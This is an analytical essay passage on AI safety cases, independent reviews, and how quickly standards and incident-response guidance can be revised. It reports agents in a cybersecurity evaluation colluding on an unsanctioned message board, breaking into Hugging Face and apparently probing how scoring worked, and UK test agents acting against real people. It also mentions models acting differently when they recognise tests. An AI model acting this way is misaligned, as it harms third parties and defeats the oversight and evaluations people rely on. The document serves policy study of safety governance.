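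Lee and colleagues, most of whom work at CSIRO, distinguish a template, which lays out a whole case, from a pattern, which is a fragment that people can combine with others. They propose four patterns for problems that engineers of ordinary machines rarely face:

| Pattern | Problem it deals with | What the developer must supply each time |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery-driven evaluation | Developers find out what a model can do only after training it | The tests, and a reason to think they would have found a dangerous ability |
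| Marginal risk without ground truth | Nobody knows the right answers, so the developer compares the system with whatever people use now | The existing system's record |
| Continuous evolution | The model changes after someone has approved it | An account of what changed and which old evidence still applies |
| Threshold-based acceptance | Somebody has to decide how much risk is tolerable | The limit, and a justification for it |

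They illustrate their approach with an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders. Officials can rarely know which bid was best, so they might argue that the AI's scores are no worse than a human panel's. But Lee and colleagues note that in such comparisons, often nobody certified the existing system either. Matching the panel may therefore be a low standard. The AI could also repeat the same mistake in every tender, whereas different panels would make different mistakes.

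Nobody has shown that these patterns make AI systems safer. Their most likely benefit is that reviewers who know a pattern also know where its arguments tend to fail. For example, a reviewer who sees a marginal-risk argument can check the baseline first.

### How the Nimrod's safety case failed

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot pipe in a compartment beside a fuel tank. A safety case for this type of aircraft had been completed the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the inquiry, reported in 2009 that writing the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

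The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did most of the work on the safety case for the Ministry of Defence. According to Haddon-Cave, nearly everyone involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, so they treated the case as paperwork to confirm this. BAE Systems left about 40% of the hazards "open" and about 30% "unclassified", and did not make this clear when it handed over the results. The case should have caught the danger that destroyed XV230.

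The main criticism of safety cases is that a team that has to show a system is safe will notice evidence that it is safe, and the finished document will look much the same whether or not anyone searched hard for evidence that it is unsafe. Safety engineers call the result "paper safety". Checklists have a similar problem, as in Ontario's operating theatres, but a safety case can mislead people more because it reads like a reasoned argument.

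Haddon-Cave thought the name "safety case" was part of the problem and proposed "risk case" instead. Feakins and colleagues report that the ministry considered and rejected risk cases. Clymer and colleagues later revived the idea for AI, suggesting that reviewers read a risk case, an argument that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. They are right about the history, but that doesn't show the newer proposal is bad. Assigning someone to argue the other side is a sensible remedy for a team that takes safety for granted.

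A challenger's approval is useful, however, only if the challenger has examined the safety case properly, which requires time, access and a reason to object. The Nimrod project's independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, endorsed BAE Systems' work without reading its reports.

Another remedy is to include the doubts in the case. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed a method in which the writers list reasons the argument could fail and then try to eliminate them. A doubt can be about the claim, the evidence or the step between them. In the clinic, a patient who had received a wrong dose would count against the claim, a miscounted test would weaken the evidence, and the objection about decimal points is about the step from evidence to claim. Under this method, confidence grows as the writers answer more doubts, so another 3,000 easy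 test leaflets would add very little.

A team that wants approval can still list only the doubts it knows how to answer. The method therefore works best when someone else can add doubts to the list and the team has to answer them.

### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues think that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. They object mainly that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. In established practice, engineers start the case when they start the design and keep revising it until the system goes out of service.

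Engineers test an aircraft engine by firing birds into it, but they don't consider it safe merely because it survived. They can also point to the design decisions that reduced the danger. An AI developer working in this way would record, before training, whether to change the training to limit the model's knowledge of weapons, or whether a new design would make the model's reasoning too hard to follow. But in many AI safety cases, the developer mostly argues that it looked for dangerous behaviour and found none.

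In one published safety case template, the claim that a model "poses no risk of novel cyberattack" rests directly on test results, with no explanation of why a model that fails those tests should be harmless. In another paper, researchers suggest turning successful arguments into fixed standards, which would remove the flexibility that made safety cases attractive.

All three researchers work at York, where much of the established method comes from, so they may overrate it. Lee and colleagues offer a partial defence of AI developers. An engineer can explain why a turbine blade holds, but nobody can trace a model's good behaviour to particular training decisions in the same detail, so the safety argument has to rely more on tests. This explains why developers rely so heavily on testing, but it doesn't excuse their silence about earlier choices. They know what they decided and which alternatives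 they rejected, even though they may not know exactly how each decision affected the model.

AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to aviation and nuclear power. Feakins and colleagues argue that this comparison no longer supports safety cases if AI developers leave out the methods those industries use.

### OpenAI's written dissent

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for the argument to be made earlier. It said structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard.

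An article on the Chinese business-news site Wallstreetcn, 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the review process:

1. The training team writes its argument, which has to cover how it trains, contains and monitors the model.
2. Another staff member writes a dissent, looking for holes in the argument and giving a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
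4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to check it.

If someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI has to start its plan for pausing all the affected training. The leader of a training run also answers for its safety case in performance reviews.

The dissent addresses the Nimrod problem more directly than most company policies do, because it assigns one person to disagree and requires the team to reply. Each leader can veto alone, so a worried leader doesn't have to persuade the others. But everyone with formal power to say no works for OpenAI, and a dissenter who delays a major run may suffer for it later. Publishing the dissents, or even the number of vetoes, would help outsiders judge whether the process ever stops anything. OpenAI was still implementing the guidelines when it announced them.

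According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to staff use and another before release. Two reviews are closer to the continuous process that Feakins and colleagues want than a single decision at launch would be.

### METR's verdicts on Anthropic's arguments

Anthropic calls its main document a Risk Report, but the August 2026 edition has the structure of a safety case. Its section on misalignment, meaning models that pursue aims their developers did not intend, has eight numbered claims. One is that severe misalignment that shows itself across all kinds of situations, and that Anthropic has failed to notice, is "very unlikely". Four smaller claims support it:

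- Experience with Anthropic's earlier models makes such misalignment unlikely.
- Experiments in which researchers deliberately designed bad training make it somewhat unlikely.
- The training that these models actually received makes it somewhat unlikely.
- Anthropic's tests of the models' behaviour make it unlikely.

The conclusion is stronger than any single claim supporting it. That can be sound, because several moderate pieces of evidence can add up to strong evidence, but only if they would not all fail for the same reason. The clinic made the same kind of assumption about its model and its pharmacist. If models behave well because they recognise that they are being tested, the results from earlier and current models could both be wrong. Anthropic lists this possibility among the section's limitations, along with the chance that models have stronger hidden abilities than it believes.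 It also had Claude review the assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own AI model, so the review was hardly independent.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's verdict in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the same methods would reveal a higher risk.

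In Clymer's terms, METR accepted the argument from weakness and gave much less credit to the others. That argument stops holding as models become more capable, so Anthropic can't assume the conclusion applies to its next model. Readers wouldn't know this if METR had reported only whether the risk was acceptable.

METR examined the risk of automated research and development in two other reviews, METR (2026) in May and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November.

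| Review | Subject | What METR could use | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, February report | The report and some private material | The report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, August report | Anthropic's internal version of the report | The risk was probably low, but the argument could not rule out misalignment |
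| November 2026 | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive other private data | The risk was low, but the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

The November finding shows what a reviewer can add. METR agreed that the models were not yet a catastrophic danger, but thought they might already have reached the point where Anthropic's policy called for more attention. METR could make this judgment partly because it had seen far more than the report.

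Anthropic had the right to veto the October review and to redact any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions, but they describe the review as relatively lightweight. More importantly, the review covered models from July and appeared in late October. METR could only publish its doubts about models that already existed, whereas the offshore regulator can refuse to let a platform operate until the regulator accepts the safety argument.

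### When nobody can judge the argument

Some critics now oppose giving safety cases that kind of legal power. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) argues against a plan under which companies would have to halt development whenever outside auditors found their safety arguments unconvincing. Westover argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a dangerously capable model is safe, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while under heavy pressure to let companies proceed. They might also treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. As a result, dangerous development would likely continue with the auditors' approval.

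A supporter could reply that an auditor who finds no compelling case should reject it. Under the offshore rules, the operator has to persuade the regulator, and ignorance counts against the operator. Westover predicts that auditors of AI companies won't be this strict when billions of dollars depend on the answer. The Nimrod safety case supports that prediction, since three organisations accepted it with most of its hazards unresolved. METR's reviews are evidence against it, as METR's staff were willing to call an argument inadequate, though no money or launch depended directly on what they said.

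Westover also objects that blocking dangerous releases comes too late, because thieves could steal a model or the methods behind it before anyone writes a case for release. OpenAI's guidelines partly address this because they apply during training, but a safety case for one training run may still cover little of a company's overall security.

Westover would prefer fixed rules as a temporary measure. One possible rule would ban companies from using any model less than six months old for AI research. The rule is crude, since it would hold back harmless models and permit a dangerous one after six months. But an inspector could enforce it by checking a date, without deciding whether the model was safe.

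## Which formats can keep pace with AI?

A rule based on a date, such as Westover's six-month ban, doesn't need rewriting each time a company releases a model. Most other written advice on AI safety needs regular revision, and some formats take much longer to revise than others.

Companies issue a system card with most major models and can change their safety frameworks every few months, while international standards bodies take years to approve a standard. The delay matters little for advice that stays true, such as giving a program no more access than it needs, but test scores and thresholds can be out of date before a committee votes on them.

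### Model releases per revision

Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, then Mythos 5.1, and then Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. That is one successor about every two and a half months. Counting other companies' models would make the interval much shorter, and ignoring minor updates would make it longer, so the last column below is only a rough guide.

| Format | Dated example | First draft to publication | Between revisions | Releases per revision |
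|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | ISO/IEC 27001: 2005, 2013, 2022 | About three years is typical | Review every five years; new editions after eight and nine | 24 per review, about 40 per edition |
| Safety case | British offshore platforms | Varies by platform | At most five years, and whenever the platform changes substantially | Up to 24 |
| Taxonomy | OWASP list for language models: August 2023, November 2024 (the "2025" edition), August 2026 | About three months for the first edition | 15 and 21 months | 6 to 8 |
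| Checklist | NeurIPS form for authors, since 2021 | Not public | Up to a year | 5 |
| Frontier safety framework | Anthropic's policy: at least five amendments from September 2023 to April 2026 | Not public | About six months on average | 2 or 3 |
| System card | Anthropic's Mythos series | Not public | A new card with each model; corrections within days | 1 |
| Design pattern | A paper from the October 2025 patterns conference | Four months from conference to publication | Whenever the authors like; the Gang of Four's book has had no second edition since 1994 | No fixed number |

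At ISO's review, the committee can confirm the old text instead of writing a new edition. ISO/IEC 42001 came out in December 2023, so its first review is due around the end of 2028. Ziosi and colleagues found that risk management standards are often abstract and that committees don't update them fast enough for frontier AI. The two problems are related, because a committee that can revise its text only every few years has good reason to keep it general.

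Frequent revision has drawbacks. If a company can amend its policy in a week, it can weaken it just as quickly. A catalogue that accepts new entries every day still needs people to process them. NIST staff, who add details such as severity to CVE entries in the National Vulnerability Database, fell far behind in 2024. In August 2026 NIST asked the public how to modernise the database. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, said that AI-driven threats were outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities and that the system needed structural changes.

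### How late standards delayed the AI Act

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver AI standards by April 2025. Their committee missed the deadline. It had started more than a year before the AI Act became law, so the requirements changed while it was drafting. It also couldn't reuse much from ISO.

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted emergency measures that let a small group of experts finish the most delayed drafts and allowed publication right after a successful first vote, without the usual second one. They hoped to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026, about three and a half years after the request. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would make about 17 releases in that time.

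Meanwhile, the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026. Without harmonised standards, companies would have had to interpret the Act's general requirements themselves. The EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and on 2 August 2028 for AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices.

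The Commission originally proposed that the duties start once the standards were ready, or by a set date at the latest. The final law has fixed dates, which is better because a slow committee can't postpone them indefinitely. But job applicants have to wait 16 months longer for the law's protection, partly because engineers had not agreed on a text. The Commission could instead have used its power under the Act to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late. That might have been quicker, but with less input from people who build and test these systems.

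### Ten practices in three months

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from each other, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been finding out how the evaluation was scored.

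About three months later, the US agencies NIST, CISA and NSA (the signals-intelligence agency) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), a guide to handling such incidents. It is for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents. It contains ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

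Each practice consists of short numbered instructions, most of which end with a code from NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a general list of security outcomes that many companies already use. For example, the instruction to limit an agent's access to what its task requires has the code PR.AA-05, which covers access permissions for people and software. A security team can therefore add agents to a process it already runs. The codes probably also helped the agencies write quickly, since they didn't have to define every control again.

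Old controls may not be enough, however. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, argues that incident-response guides such as NIST's SP 800-61 don't adequately cover systems whose reasons for acting nobody can observe. Responders who can't tell which part went wrong may have to shut down everything. The October practices draw on SP 800-61, which NIST plans to update. NIST last revised it in April 2025, more than twelve years after the previous version.

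The agencies left some difficult matters for later, including a common scale for incident severity and advice on using AI agents to test the controls on critical systems by attacking them. The missing scale is a serious gap, because some practices may apply only to incidents above a certain severity. For now, each organisation has to devise its own scale, so two companies could have the same kind of break-in and only one of them treat it as serious.

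The guide and the press release, NSA (2026), also describe control incidents differently. The guide defines one as a significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks the operator's rules or controls. An agent that obeys a planted instruction doesn't qualify, because an attacker instructed it. The press release describes these incidents as actions with real-world effects outside the user's intent. By that description, the travel agent that forwarded a customer's messages would count, but an agent that escaped its test environment and did no damage outside might not. The guide's definition is the one to follow, but reviewers might have caught the difference in a longer round of comments.

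The speed is still impressive. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants on 14 May 2026 and took almost six months, until 2 November, just to report what they thought (*Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). The comparison isn't quite fair, since the agencies could use what they had heard at the workshop when they wrote the practices. Nobody has yet shown that companies follow the practices or have fewer incidents as a result.

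### Britain's route from best practice to standards

During one of the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests, agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. The institute reported this in August 2026, paused its riskiest tests and promised changes. Less than two months later, on 1 October, it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests, and could now resume most of its evaluations.

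Getting several countries to agree takes longer. The international network of AI safety institutes, which has ten members, formed in 2024. AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network completed its first best-practice document, which is voluntary, in July 2026, at least 18 months later.

In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute explains that AI progress has outpaced several methods of managing risk, especially because dangers now appear while a model is still in development. The institute plans to work out best practice with companies first, and this could later inform formal technical standards, which are slower to develop. It does not want to make the practices compulsory.

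A recent precedent is the UK government's code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, published in January 2025. ETSI, a European standards body, turned it into a technical specification within months and a full European standard in about a year. ETSI could move quickly because it started from a complete text on a subject where experts already agreed on most of the basics. Advice on how to contain an agent that looks for ways out of its test environment will probably be harder to settle.

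*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) argued that these institutes were well placed for such work because they have technical staff, international contacts and the ability to bring people together. But the UK institute needs to see new models to maintain its expertise. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that it has no legal power to demand access and relies on companies' goodwill. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute before release shows how easily this arrangement can fail. A standard based on the models that companies chose to share could miss problems in other models.

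### Advice that lasted and advice that expired

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, two computer scientists at MIT, described the principle of least privilege, under which every program and user should have only the access needed for the job. More than fifty years later, the principle is the first instruction in the October practices. It has lasted because it assumes very little about how a program will go wrong. A buggy payroll program, a hijacked web browser and an AI agent that pursues the wrong goal all do less damage if they can reach fewer files.

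Independent review lasts for a similar reason. It deals with reviewers' incentives, which don't change when a company retrains its model. AI auditors would have the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat if the companies they audit chose and paid them.

Some general headings have lasted too. In October 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* listed promising practices and warned that they were still evolving. Most of its headings, such as model evaluation, security and vulnerability reporting, would fit easily into a company framework written in 2026, though the details under them have become outdated faster.

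Numerical thresholds go out of date soonest. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. When legislators agreed on this figure in December 2023, very few models had reached it. By 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30. The threshold was meant to pick out exceptional models, but it had begun to include ordinary ones. It could also miss dangerous ones as companies learn to get more ability from less computation. Test scores go out of date too. OpenAI's multiple-choice virology test, for example, could no longer distinguish o3 from its predecessor.

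Advice about how to use models can expire almost as quickly. In 2022, researchers found that language models solved more problems if the user told them to think step by step, and guides soon recommended this instruction. In 2024, OpenAI advised developers to leave it out when using its new reasoning models, which already worked step by step.

Bad advice can also survive long after the evidence has turned against it, because revising the original document doesn't revise all the copies. NIST guidance from 2004 encouraged people to mix different kinds of characters in their passwords and change them regularly. Many people responded by putting a "1" at the end of a familiar word and making it a "2" the next time. NIST reversed the advice in 2017, but by then companies had written it into their own policies and software, and many employees still have to change their passwords on schedule.

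One sentence can mix advice that lasts with advice that goes out of date. The rule "Skilled testers must fail to get past the safeguards for 500 hours" rests on a sound principle, that people with time and skill should attack the safeguards before criminals do. But 500 hours may be far too few once testers can run thousands of AI agents at once. An editor who writes the principle and the number separately can update the number later without reopening the argument about the principle.

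### Ways to revise faster

Legislators already do this by putting changeable details where officials can amend them. The Commission can change the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold without a new law. A standard for the travel agent could require that hostile web pages never cause the agent to send private data to a stranger, and an annex could list the attacks a laboratory must try. Editors could replace the annex every three months. But important decisions could move into the annex, where fewer people notice them. If the editors dropped the hardest attacks, the standard would become much weaker even though its main text stayed the same.

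Expiry dates force someone to look at a document again. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, lets its working drafts expire after six months unless someone replaces them. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, proposes a US federal scheme for AI that would end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. At its 2026 pace, Anthropic would make 43 releases in that time, so the expiry date would work as a check on the law as a whole but could not keep its technical content current. A regulator who can update the standards would have to do that.

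ARI would also forbid the regulator from lowering a standard below a level already set. This would stop companies from talking their way out of a requirement, as they have with some of their own commitments. But it could also preserve requirements that turn out to be useless, if dropping one counted as lowering the standard. If such a rule had covered NIST's password advice, officials could have struggled to remove that advice. The rule works better for a goal, such as a maximum leak rate, than for a method of reaching it.

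Public change logs take little work to keep and let readers see what an editor has changed. They are most useful when each entry gives a reason, because critics can ask whether that reason still holds. But a log can't prevent a bad change, and only people who already follow the document are likely to read it.

NIST's "zero drafts", a pilot that began in 2025, shorten the drafting stage of a formal standard. NIST collects comments, writes a fairly complete text and gives it to a standards body, whose members can change it and vote as usual. The first subjects were the documentation of models and datasets, and the testing of AI systems. People who can't spend three years on a committee can still comment on the early text. The later votes take as long as before, so the method may save months but not years. It also gives NIST more influence, because a committee short of time will probably amend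 NIST's text instead of starting again.

Engineers can also write practice as a test. A set of 500 hostile hotel pages would let the travel company test a new model's resistance to prompt injection the afternoon it arrives, which a paragraph of advice to developers would not. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that safety organisations elsewhere have adopted evaluation tools released by the UK institute. When a shared tool is corrected, its users get the correction with the next update, but mistakes spread just as quickly.

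Tests become less useful over time, however, because attackers find new methods, test questions leak into training data, and some models behave differently when they recognise a test. Someone has to keep adding cases and removing those that are no longer informative. Tool defaults need less attention when they enforce a restriction, as memory-safe languages do. For example, an agent framework that starts every new agent with no permissions would apply least privilege however often the model changed.

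### Instructions for AI agents

Agents read quickly and don't need training courses, so written practice might reach them more easily than it reaches people. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues tested something close to this in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026). They asked single agents and teams of one manager agent and eight programmer agents to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Earlier research had found that a team of agents could act less safely than one agent running on the same model.

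The researchers set two goals that no program could meet together. It had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. The test group had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so even a perfect program would have to treat 27:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient.

Agents therefore had to choose between safety and cost. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than a single agent did. With two weaker models, the gap was 5 points or less.

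The researchers then changed how the teams worked. In one version, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system and gave it to every programmer before dividing up the work. In another, it made one programmer responsible for the safety of the finished program, with permission to change anyone's code. Across all five models, the estimated improvements over an ordinary team were:

| Arrangement | Extra sepsis cases caught, in percentage points |
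|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 (not statistically significant) |
| Safety specification | 15.2 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 |
| Specification and safety lead | 31.8 |
| One agent working alone | 24.1 |

The specification helped, and it seems to have done so mainly by making each agent more cautious in its own part of the work, rather than by making agents take responsibility. They were no more likely to test the finished program or discover that it missed patients. The safety lead did increase testing and attempts to fix what the tests revealed. This fits the evidence from hospitals, where checklists seemed to work best when someone had the authority to stop a colleague.

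On a second task, recommending news articles, the specification and the lead each gave uneven results alone. Using both was again the most reliable, although teams running on one model, Opus 4.6, still scored 8 points below a single agent. All the models came from Anthropic, which also employs two of the researchers. Anthropic had released three newer models in the Mythos series by the time the study appeared in November 2026, which shows how hard it is for research to keep up.

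The manager wrote a new specification for every project, so this kind of document has no revision cycle. It can refer to the tools and dangers of that particular job. But it will only be as good as the manager's understanding of safety, and a person may never read it. A company could reduce this risk by giving the manager a short list of durable requirements, written by people, and letting it fill in the details.

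Design patterns could supply such a list. *Patterns for a New Generation* (Corneli, Danoff and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype in which coding agents choose from a library of patterns as they work. Each pattern describes a context, a tension, an action and the reason for it. The agent records why it chose a pattern and what happened afterwards, so people can use the record to improve the pattern. In principle, the library could improve with every job rather than only when a new edition comes out.

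The prototype guides agents without controlling them. It gives each candidate pattern a score, *G*, where lower is better, and suggests one with probability proportional to e^(−*G*/τ). If τ is high, the choice is nearly random, which lets the agent try patterns with little evidence behind them. That is reasonable for exploring new ways to write software, but a safety rule is of little use if an agent follows it only some of the time.

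The prototype also rates a pattern's reliability partly by whether its entry has any text in the evidence field. A pattern with evidence and no further steps to take gets 0.9, while one with neither gets 0.2. The program doesn't check the quality of the evidence, so an agent could raise a bad pattern's rating by filling in that field. Corneli and colleagues present the system as a proof of concept and have not yet connected the agents' records to outside checks such as software tests. They also advise users to tell an agent not to use patterns by default, because otherwise it will probably use them everywhere, and unnecessary patterns can cause problems, as they did for Prechelt's programmers.

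### Too early or too late

The password rules show the danger of turning weak advice into a standard too early. Companies spend money complying, auditors learn to check for compliance, and the people who know the advice doesn't work have to persuade everyone else to drop it. An added danger in AI is that a company that meets an outdated threshold can truthfully say its model passed.

Waiting is also dangerous. In July 2025, Somani, Friedman and colleagues urged governments and companies to develop emergency plans for AI systems that escape human control (*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, 2025). The three US agencies published their practices 15 months later, after the break-in at Hugging Face. Earlier plans might not have prevented the break-in, but a good one would at least have settled who stops the agents and who warns the victims. In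 November 2026, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the most capable models were advancing faster than people's ability to manage the risks. They listed compulsory incident reporting and a power to stop dangerous systems among the gaps in British law.

Filling those two gaps doesn't require a settled science of AI. A duty to report an incident within days and a rule about who may shut a system down will both still make sense if next year's models work differently, so governments lose little by writing such rules early. They have more reason to wait before putting a test score into law, or to let a regulator change the score quickly.

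It is harder to decide how many people should write the first version. A few authors can finish in weeks, but they may overlook problems that outsiders would notice, or write rules that suit themselves. In July 2026, the US government was negotiating with AI companies over voluntary standards for releasing new models. Stan (2026), in *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models*, reported that the standards would set benchmarks and timelines and that an announcement could come within a week. The following month, the White House declined to publish the resulting framework. This may have saved time, but it meant that nobody outside the talks could correct the framework's mistakes.

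A large committee can find more mistakes and has a better claim to speak for the people affected. Companies also gain when countries agree on standards, since a developer that sells in 50 countries would rather run one set of tests than 50. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September 2026, calls for common measurements and incident reporting across countries. Europe's experience suggests that such agreement could take several years.

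Publishing a short first version quickly and marking it as provisional avoids some of the harm on both sides. The October practices do this fairly well. They are labelled version 1.0, identify what is missing, and describe the details as likely to change with new technical solutions. The label will help only if version 1.1 appears before companies have built their procedures around the gaps.
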